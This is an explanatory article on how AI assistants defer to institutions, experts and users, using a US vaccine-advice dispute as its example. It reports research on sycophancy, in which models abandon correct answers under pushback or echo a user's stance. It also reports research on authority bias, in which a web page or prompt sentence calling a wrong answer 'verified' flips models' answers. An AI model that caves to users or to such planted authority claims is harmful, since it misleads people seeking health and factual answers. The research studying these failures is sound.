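# When AI Assistants Should Defer to Authoritative Sources and Expert Consensus

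## What it means for an AI assistant to defer

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which learns to predict words from a very large body of text before developers train it further to give useful answers. People ask assistants about medicines, tax rules, history and the news. An assistant can't observe the facts behind most of these questions itself, so it depends on what people and institutions have written. Deference means adopting or reporting a source's claim because of who the source is, not because one has weighed its evidence. People defer to doctors and encyclopedias every day, but they disagree about whose claims an assistant should accept this way, and when.

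### One question, three answers

Suppose a parent in the United States asks an AI assistant, "Is the flu vaccine safe for my child?" The assistant could repeat the advice of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. An authoritative source is one that a ranking, rating or rule treats as more reliable than others before anyone examines the specific claim it makes. A rule that ranks the CDC above other sources therefore makes it an authoritative source.

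Until January 2026, the CDC recommended a yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or older. Then the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, moved flu and five other childhood vaccines out of the routine schedule and left the decision to parents and their doctors, according to *AI Health Tools Raise Safety Concerns*, a bulletin from the US health-policy research organisation KFF. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for children's doctors, continued to recommend all six. Axios' *Trump's vaccine changes pit doctors against the government* reported that at least 19 states sided with the Academy. An assistant that repeats official advice now has to choose whose advice to repeat. A recommendation also answers a slightly different question from the parent's, because it combines risk, benefit and cost into one piece of advice.

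Expert consensus is a position that most qualified specialists in a field share, whether or not an official body has adopted it. More than 200 medical, public health and patient groups asked Congress to investigate the new federal vaccine schedule, so in this case the federal position differed from the prevailing professional one. Consensus does not require unanimity. Axios cites a 2022 study in which 10% of primary care doctors did not agree that vaccines are safe.

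Alternatively, the assistant could weigh the studies. It would explain that flu vaccines contain inactivated or weakened virus that cannot cause flu, that side effects can feel like a mild flu, and that vaccinated people do not catch other infections more often. It would add that single trials are usually too small to measure rare outcomes such as death, but meta-analyses, which pool many studies, show a lower risk of hospitalisation and death among vaccinated people. All of this is in KFF's summary of the evidence. The answer then rests on data the parent could in principle look up, but the assistant still defers to the researchers on what they measured.

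Finally, the assistant could defer to the parent by repeating what the parent's own side believes. In a poll by KFF and the Washington Post, a quarter of parents thought the CDC recommended too many vaccines. If the wording of the question suggests that this parent agrees with them, the assistant might reply that many parents find the schedule excessive and that caution is reasonable. The first claim is true as a report of opinion, but neither claim bears on whether the vaccines are safe.

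A developer decides which of these answers the parent gets by setting a source policy, the set of choices that determines which sources an assistant uses and how much weight it gives them. The policy covers which bodies count as official, what happens when they disagree, and whether the assistant consults professional fact-checkers or a crowd-based check such as Community Notes, in which users of the platform X write and rate corrections.

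### Where deference enters an assistant

Some of an AI assistant's deference comes from the text its model learns from before anyone teaches it to behave as an assistant. Developers call the result of this first stage a base model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, running from base model to finished product. They gave each version a multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with a sentence in which somebody named an answer, and measured how far the sentence shifted the model's probabilities towards that answer. In every base model, a professor who specialised in the topic caused a larger shift than an unreliable speaker did. The base models had picked up this ranking of sources from human writing, without being instructed to rank them.

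Developers then train the base model on feedback. People, or AI models standing in for them, grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better-graded ones. Developers can deliberately include expert judgment at this stage. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians across 60 countries who write realistic health scenarios and detailed rubrics for a good response, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. A model that scores well on such rubrics has learned the physicians' view of a good answer without citing any of them. Training on feedback can also unintentionally make models give in to unsupported objections. After the models had answered, Yao and colleagues replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, while every version that had gone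 through the later training dropped correct answers more often than its base did.

Written instructions are the second route. Developers publish behaviour rules for their models, and they or their business customers also write a system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the conversation begins and that the user does not normally see. A single line in it, such as an instruction to follow the CDC on vaccines, can change the answer for every user at once without retraining.

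The third is retrieval, the step in which an assistant searches for documents and reads them before answering. Retrieval supplies facts that are missing from the training text or newer than it. But even when the search works as intended, other people's claims of authority can influence the answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that correctly states a museum's closing time, runs a web search, finds a page where someone calls a different time "verified", and switches to that wrong time.

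Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added one sentence attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the models then changed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. When the researchers varied the wording on five models, hedged wording changed the fewest answers in every model and "verified" changed the most, so the models were responding to the claim of authority and not merely to an extra sentence. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found the same pattern in mathematical, legal and medical questions across 11 models. The more expert the endorser of a wrong answer, the more often the models adopted it and the more confident they were in it. Kumar and Chopra placed their sentences directly in the prompt and ran no live searches, so their percentages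 show how models treat a false endorsement once it reaches them, not how often real searches deliver one.

### Deference to the user

Researchers call excessive deference to the user sycophancy, the opposite failure from excessive deference to institutions. Assistants vary widely in how prone they are to it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures it using prompts about 349 factual propositions, some written from a believer's standpoint and some from a sceptic's. AI judges estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the proposition. The score is the slope of the reply's support on the prompt's support, so at a score of 20 the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. The study excluded prompts that offered new evidence, since changing an answer in response to evidence is not pandering. Among current flagship models, Anthropic's Claude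 Fable 5 scored about zero and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 28.

Those figures come from conversations. When the user instead assigned a task that rested on a doubtful claim, every model deferred more, and Fable 5's figure rose to 19. A parent who asks whether the vaccine is safe may therefore get a more direct answer than one who asks for help writing a letter to refuse it.

The experiments suggest that the two failures need different fixes. Kumar and Chopra searched open models for a "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when a prompt contains an endorsement. They fitted one direction to endorsements by a source and another to endorsements by a user, then subtracted each in turn and counted how often the model still adopted the wrong answer. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points.

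| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Cutting deference to sources made GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, agree with mistaken users modestly more often. In the other two models, agreement with both sources and mistaken users fell. In all three, removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place. A developer could therefore train a model to disagree with mistaken users and find that it still defers to any page marked "verified".

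A more common side effect is that a model that resists its users also resists good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models changed an answer when a user suggested a different one and when a source described as trustworthy did. On half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned models only against deferring to the user also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

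Training can do the same damage. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to keep its answers under pressure. On a fact-verification dataset, the rate at which it gave in to unsupported objections fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its own mistakes when shown a passage that proved it wrong also fell, by 48.9 to 53.7 points depending on how the researchers presented the passage.

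These results are consistent with each other if the two kinds of deference share only some of their machinery. Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 internal weights that contributed most to sycophancy in each of two small models, then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights appeared in both sets. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the overlap between the two kinds is substantial but far from complete. Blunt remedies for sycophancy probably affect the weights that both kinds share.

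### How many people one error can reach

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the company's method can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said the volume of search-like queries was about 20% of Google's, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises figures from the newsletter Big Technology. Practical guidance was the largest category of consumer requests in September 2026, at 28.1%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). That category includes tutoring and ideas as well as health and fitness questions, so it overstates the share of requests with a factual answer.

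The best usage data is on health. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fierce Healthcare. KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms. Other factual uses are also common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 42% of adults search for information with chatbots and 13% get news from them.

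At that volume, even a small error rate affects many people. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong official claim to one in a thousand of its weekly health users, the claim would reach 300,000 people within a week.

### The charge and the defence

Critics start from institutional error, in which an official or professional body makes a false or overconfident claim and those who rely on it repeat it. A wrong recommendation used to pass through doctors, journalists and librarians, some of whom objected, but an assistant that defers repeats it to all its users at once, in the same confident tone. The critics add that choosing the authorities is a form of control, now held by a few companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which concerns officials who use these tools, warns that chatbots select what to present as "consensus" and can state institutional assumptions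 as neutral facts. When many officials put similar questions to similar tools, their agreement may come from the tools. Critics also argue that deference weakens epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs through their own reasoning with access to the relevant evidence. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, gave the popular version of this argument on a podcast when he told parents to "do your own research" and said that a good mother does not simply trust the experts.

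Defenders of deference reply that most people who challenge a consensus are wrong. A consensus usually has many rival positions that contradict each other, and at most one of them can be true, so a challenger picked at random is probably wrong even when the specialists are wrong too. Most users also cannot check the evidence themselves. A parent with a question about a vaccine does not have the training to judge a meta-analysis or the time to read one, and 44% of US adults told KFF they were not confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. An assistant that did not defer would have to answer from its own reading of the studies or from the user's opinion, and defenders expect either to mislead more parents than the specialists would.

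## Deciding when to defer to experts

A parent who gets different vaccine advice from the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics has to choose between two groups of experts without being an expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/two-expert problem. The novice doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject enough to judge the experts by them, so she needs another way to decide whom to believe. Developers face the same problem when they write a source policy, and an assistant faces it whenever the policy leaves the choice open.

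### Five kinds of evidence about experts

For Goldman, an expert holds many more true beliefs about a field than most people do and has the skill to answer new questions in it. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without meeting that standard, and a novice usually sees only the reputation. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help her:

- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
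- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past successes and failures

A novice has trouble judging experts by their arguments because she can't tell whether most of the premises are true. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He trusts a quick, smooth manner much less, since coached witnesses have it too. An assistant can read the full exchange in specialist journals, while a newspaper reader may get one sentence from each side. But Kumar and Chopra's experiments with "verified" wrong answers showed that assistants are also easily swayed.

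Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to study. An assistant can check the funding statements of several hundred papers in minutes, which few patients would attempt. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to find, because there may be no unbiased source for comparison.

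Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A statement that only specialists can judge today may later become obvious to everyone. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. Once a novice has confirmed a few experts this way, she can also give some credit to the people they trained. Goldman admits that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's record. An assistant with retrieval often can check a record if the outcomes became public, and this is its biggest advantage over a person. Its advantage is smallest for credentials, since a patient can look up a doctor's licence too.

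Assistants can also count how many experts agree far faster than a person can, but the count is easy to misread.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If every member of a group has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. For example, if 101 experts are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

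Now suppose all 101 experts copy the same source on half of the questions, and that source is also right 60% of the time. The majority is right on 98% of the questions the experts judge separately and 60% of the questions where they copy. Its overall accuracy therefore falls to about 79%, which is about what a majority of 15 independent experts would achieve.

The loss is greater if each expert decides separately when to copy the source, because about half the group then repeats the source's answer on each question. Those copied answers are enough to decide nearly every vote, so the majority is right only as often as the source is.

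| Group (each expert, and the shared source, right 60% of the time) | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 3 independent experts | 65% |
| 15 independent experts | 79% |
| 101 independent experts | 98% |
| 101 experts who all copy one source on the same half of the questions | 79% |
| 101 experts who each copy it on a sixth of the questions, chosen separately | 80% |
| 101 experts who each copy it on half of the questions, chosen separately | 60% |

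Goldman reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a belief. Let H be a claim that two experts, X and Y, both believe. The strength of their joint opinion as evidence for H is a ratio, which splits into two parts:

P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false)
= [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

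The first bracket is the strength of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Y adds something if she would sometimes catch X's mistakes, either by running her own experiment or by looking for faults in X's reasons.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Someone who copies an opinion can add information by choosing carefully whom to copy. If many good doctors compare several guidelines and settle on the same one, their choice is evidence of its quality. Goldman's point still holds for people who copy without comparing.

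Experts can also make the same errors without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists common causes of this, including shared evidence, methods and concepts. When the shared evidence is misleading, most of the group will probably be wrong, and adding members makes a wrong majority more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's theorem with one whose assumptions are easier to defend. In their version, which is related to Krishna Ladha's 1993 work on correlated votes, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

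An assistant should ask how many separate bodies of evidence support a consensus. Twenty guidelines that all rely on one trial provide little more evidence than the trial itself and whatever checking went into them. An assistant should also give less weight to agreement among several AI assistants, because they learned from much of the same text.

### When a convincing argument should change the answer

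The consensus can still be probably right when the assistant finds no flaw in a user's argument against it. Suppose specialists agree on 1,000 questions and are right on 950 of them. Suppose also that a dissenting argument looks convincing in 80% of the cases where the consensus is wrong and in 20% of the cases where it is right. The assistant will then see 40 convincing arguments against a wrong consensus and 190 against a right one. The consensus is therefore right in 190 of the 230 cases where the argument looks convincing, or about 83%.

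These inputs are illustrative, and different ones can reverse the verdict. The consensus becomes more likely wrong than right if any one of the following holds while the other inputs stay the same:

- The specialists are right less than 80% of the time to begin with.
- A dissenting argument looks convincing in fewer than about 4% of the cases where the consensus is right, so that a convincing one is rare and informative.
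- The assistant meets three convincing arguments that are independent of each other. The chance that the consensus is right falls to 54% after two and 23% after three.

Other changes make the consensus more likely to be right. Skilled advocates can make weak arguments look good, and an assistant that knows little about a field will find many such arguments persuasive. If dissent looks convincing in 60% of the cases where the consensus is right, the consensus still has a 93% chance of being right.

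A developer can estimate these inputs. The rate at which medicine reverses its own recommendations is a starting estimate of how often a medical consensus is wrong. The developer can also test the assistant on old disputes with known outcomes to measure how often it accepts the losing argument, as long as it did not learn the outcomes in training.

The harm each kind of error would do matters as well as its probability. With an 83% chance that the consensus is right, following it is better unless following a wrong consensus would do almost five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An assistant can also report the consensus and mention the objection, which takes little effort and is often the best response to a 17% chance of error.

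### Whether expert opinion replaces one's own reasons

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the assistant should weigh its own reading of an argument against the experts' opinion. Some philosophers deny this. Joseph Raz, who wrote about political and legal authority, held that an authority's judgment pre-empts one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of adding to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. She compares this kind of deference to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who does this may be in a hurry, but she does not weigh that against the law.

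In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) sets out the main argument for always deferring to an authority before rejecting it. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are, and you form your own view first, then give the authority's view some extra weight. When you end up agreeing with the authority, you are wrong as often as it is. When you keep your own view instead, you are wrong as often as you always were, which is more often than the authority. So you can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

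Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by guessing green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey's best objection is that a patient should refuse if a doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by weighing it against what she already knows. Lackey also points out that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, as the CDC and the Academy do. And she denies that constant deference gives the best record, because a person who follows the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful would do better.

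Lackey's own view is that experts are advisers whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others, as it is for a jury that hears experts from both sides. The best objection is that laypeople are bad at weighing technical evidence. Thomas Grundmann makes this precise in *Preemptive Authority* by arguing that a specialist has probably already considered whatever evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds that evidence to the specialist's verdict counts it twice. If this moves her away from the verdict, she is probably making a mistake. Lackey replies that a layperson can weigh evidence about the expert's reliability, which may be strong enough to settle the matter. That reply works for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it is less convincing for someone who has read a few studies and only half understood them.

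The two views differ less in practice than they appear to. Grundmann limits pre-emption to cases where there is no reason to think that the layperson has evidence the expert has not seen, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence supports more than one reasonable answer. Even then, the expert's view replaces only reasons from within the field, so a layperson may still reject one specialist's claim because most other specialists do.

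How much an assistant should defer therefore depends largely on whether specialists have already answered the argument it is considering. It can often find out by searching for published replies. It should give very little weight to an argument that specialists examined and rejected years ago, but real weight to a trial published after the official guidance. This approach keeps most of the protection that pre-emption offers and still lets the assistant notice when an authority is badly wrong.

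### When the assistant is as reliable as the experts

Raz's argument works only if the authority is more reliable than whoever defers to it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to respond when experts conflict: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the experts. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts because training gives experts a large advantage on the issue. An assistant that matched the experts on the issue would not have that reason to set its own assessment aside.

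An assistant as accurate as the experts would be one more expert. Suppose that an assistant and a panel of specialists are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. An assistant that learned the subject from the panel's own publications will share many of the panel's errors, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that the panel is right.

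Forecasting offers some of the clearest comparisons between AI and human experts. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters assign probabilities to the same future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

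Other results are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He noted that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

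Some of this success may come from copying. According to *The copier line*, a program that repeated the market price shown with each question would have scored better than 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, and none of them demonstrably beat that price. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its results are better evidence of independent skill.

The tournaments also show that a larger team can forecast worse than a smaller one. A team of all 274 bots scored -12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. Metaculus saw a similar decline in the spring and linked it to the lower skill of the added bots.

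Skill at forecasting may not carry over to medicine, so an assistant that forecasts well may still need to defer to medical experts. Metaculus asked, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Every scored question had a definite answer within months, so developers can see which methods work and improve them. A doctor's advice is harder to check because the patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Rare harms show up only in large studies, sometimes years later. The right advice may also depend on an examination or a medical history that the assistant never sees.

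Human expertise is similarly narrow. Matt Grawitch, in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, attributes expertise to long experience with a field's recurring patterns, which teaches people what cues matter. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* recounts the well-known case of Linus Pauling, an expert chemist who strayed outside his field when he promoted vitamin C.

Assistants may be as good at medicine as they are at forecasting, but only testing them on medical tasks can show whether they are. Benjamin Lange notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that AI systems already read some medical scans more accurately than doctors do. That result supports relying on those systems for those scans, but it does not show that a general assistant should overrule a vaccine guideline.

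### Matching deference to the question

Lange proposes a rule for people who rely on AI that also suits an assistant that relies on experts. The assistant would defer by default, but reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which the authority has proved reliable, the authority shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the assistant has evidence that the authority probably did not consider.

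The table applies these tests to common kinds of question. When a mistake would be very harmful, an assistant has reason to demand stronger evidence before contradicting the experts, and also to tell the user about a serious minority view. Questions of value need separate treatment because experts have no track record of being right about them. Lackey observes that hospital ethics consultants mostly help doctors and families think through their options and seldom tell them what to do.

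| Kind of question | Track record | Independence of the experts | Cost of error | Recommended deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction that anyone can check later, such as an eclipse date | Long and public | High; many people calculate it separately | Usually low | Almost complete; state the answer as fact |
| Well-studied medical question, such as the safety of a long-used vaccine | Good, but visible mainly through large studies | Fairly high if separate teams ran the studies | High | Strong; depart only for evidence that specialists have not considered |
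| New medical question, such as the long-term effects of a recently approved drug | Short | Low if most advice rests on one or two trials | High | Moderate; give the official advice and say how limited the evidence is |
| Forecast of a political or economic event | Measurable; the best bots roughly match professionals | Low if forecasters all see the same market price | Varies | Partial; combine expert forecasts with the assistant's own |
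| Calculation or proof that a computer can check | Matters little after a successful check | Matters little after a successful check | Varies | Very low; a successful check outweighs expert opinion |
| Choice that depends on values, such as whether to continue a treatment | None on the choice itself | Often unclear; experts may share the same values | High for the person choosing | Strong on the medical facts, none on the final choice |

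## Choosing the sources: rankings, ratings and fact-check partnerships

A developer who wants an assistant to defer strongly to experts on vaccine safety still has to choose which websites it will read. Nobody can run Goldman's tests on millions of sites, so developers rely on others' judgments, such as a search engine's ranking, a rating company's scores or a fact-checker's verdicts. Most of these systems began with another purpose, like helping advertisers avoid certain websites or moderating a social network, and that purpose shapes what they measure.

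### How a search engine ranks pages

Retrieval usually relies on a search engine, whose ranking has done most of the choosing before the language model reads a word.

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described their original method, PageRank, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). They treated a link from one page to another as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. In its usual form, the score of page A is

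PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.04 and ten outgoing links adds 0.85 × 0.004, or 0.0034, to the score of each page it links to. A computer starts by giving every page the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

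A link shows that someone found a page worth mentioning, but not why. A doctor who links to a page about a vaccine myth to refute it raises that page's score. Many links are also copied from other links, so they have the same weakness as experts who copy each other. Google now combines links with many other signals, including the words on the page, the expertise of the source and the user's language and location.

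### What Google's raters do

Google also uses outside contractors, called search quality raters, to judge results using a public manual of more than 180 pages. Google (2026) told the UK's competition authority that the manual's core concept is trust, meaning whether a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Raters assess trust by asking whether the author has experience of the topic and expertise in it, and whether the page is authoritative about it. Google abbreviates experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust to E-E-A-T.

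The standard is stricter for what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The September 2025 edition explicitly added election and voting information, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content*. A patient's account of living with cancer can earn a good rating for experience, but advice on treating cancer needs expertise. Google tells raters to give the lowest rating to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus.

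Google uses ratings to test changes to its search results, and a rating does not directly move the page that receives it. Suppose an engineer proposes giving hospital websites more weight in searches about symptoms. Raters see results with and without the change and say which they prefer and why. Google then shows the change to a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares what they click on and how often they abandon a search. Engineers and analysts review the data and decide whether to launch. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 124,942 side-by-side tests, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches in 2023.

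Google told the UK authority that it designs its algorithms to return results that are good in the way its rater manual describes, so a new definition of quality can change the position of pages that no rater has seen. Google's comparison of the ratings to feedback cards from a restaurant's diners, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Clarify E-E-A-T & Quality Rater Guidelines Documentation*, understates this influence. Google also uses the ratings more directly. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, described a ranking model called RankEmbed that relies on search logs and scores from human raters.

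Unlike the ratings, the live experiments measure what people choose, and a page that tells anxious parents what they hoped to hear may get plenty of clicks. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a summary of a Google executive's testimony in the same case, lists both click data and human raters as influences on results. Google's ranking therefore reflects people's choices as well as reliability.

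This ranking feeds most directly into AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google added examples of them to the manual in September 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called the update minor and said it did not change its rating guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about how the search tools in their assistants rank pages.

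### YouTube's labels for health sources

YouTube labels some health sources by their credentials. In 2021 a group of experts convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed that credible health sources should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. YouTube used these principles to select hospitals, universities and public health bodies. It added a panel under their videos describing the source, for example as an accredited hospital, and put the videos on a separate shelf in health search results. In 2022 it let individual doctors and nurses apply. They must prove they hold a licence, and their channels must already have a minimum audience.

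The label certifies the channel rather than each video, so a licensed cardiologist keeps it when talking about vaccines. The minimum audience requirement also excludes careful doctors with few viewers. An assistant that reads only a video's transcript will not see the label unless its developer provides it.

### NewsGuard's scores

NewsGuard is an American company whose journalists score news websites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria.

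| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
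| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst assesses each site and asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site is likely to fail. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable and those that score from 75 to 99 as "Generally Credible".

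Under these weights, a site that fails only the first criterion still scores 78. It would probably fail the second too, because NewsGuard lists repeated false content as a reason for failing both, but it would still score 60, which is above the unreliable bands. A site that reports accurately but fails all four transparency criteria, the last four in the table, scores 75. A developer who admits every site above 60 or 75 is therefore mixing accuracy with transparency. It would be safer to require a pass on the first criterion and treat the rest as secondary. NewsGuard acknowledges a smaller flaw of the same kind, which is that professional outlets that withhold their reporters' names to protect them score 95 instead of 100.

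Critics most often cite the score of China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that NewsGuard rates it more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. NewsGuard's criteria can produce this result without any political motive. A government-owned outlet that uncritically quotes its owner's false claims fails the first criterion only "in some cases", and it can still earn points for naming its owner and labelling its advertisements. But the comparison does show why an overall score is a poor guide for an assistant. A single number covers all of a state newspaper's reporting, which may be accurate about a new railway line and useless about the treatment of dissidents.

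NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies in February 2023. It says developers can use the data to fine-tune a model (train it further) to favour sources with high scores, and to check the model's answers against a list of debunked claims. Microsoft's assistant was the first to get access, and NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024) states that the ratings could inform its output. NewsGuard also says that observers have praised Copilot's answers about the news as more accurate, but it was selling the data at the time.

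Microsoft later let a contract with NewsGuard lapse. A spokesman confirmed this to the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, for its article *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*. The article concerned a search tool for schools, and the spokesman did not mention Copilot.

NewsGuard has since found ways to reach users without the developers' help. It announced that subscribers can see its scores beside each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A reader can see, for example, that an answer relies on TASS, the Russian state news agency, which scores 15, but the scores do not change the answer. NewsGuard also runs its own chatbot, which answers only from news sites it considers reliable, and ABC 17 News reported that NewsGuard plans to pay the publishers.

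### The political and legal dispute over NewsGuard

Republican officials accuse NewsGuard of using its ratings to cut off advertising to conservative outlets. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, wrote that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records going back to 2018 about NewsGuard's methods, journalism and customers. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then asked the agency to withdraw the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

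NewsGuard sued in February 2026. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) relied on a Supreme Court decision that the government may not decide what counts as a proper balance of private expression. NewsGuard also denied being biased, pointing out in a petition to the FTC (NewsGuard, 2026) that Fox News scores higher than the left-leaning MSNBC. That comparison proves little about thousands of ratings, and neither does the one between China Daily and Newsmax. A fair test would have reviewers score a random sample of sites without knowing which outlets they were reading, then compare their scores with NewsGuard's.

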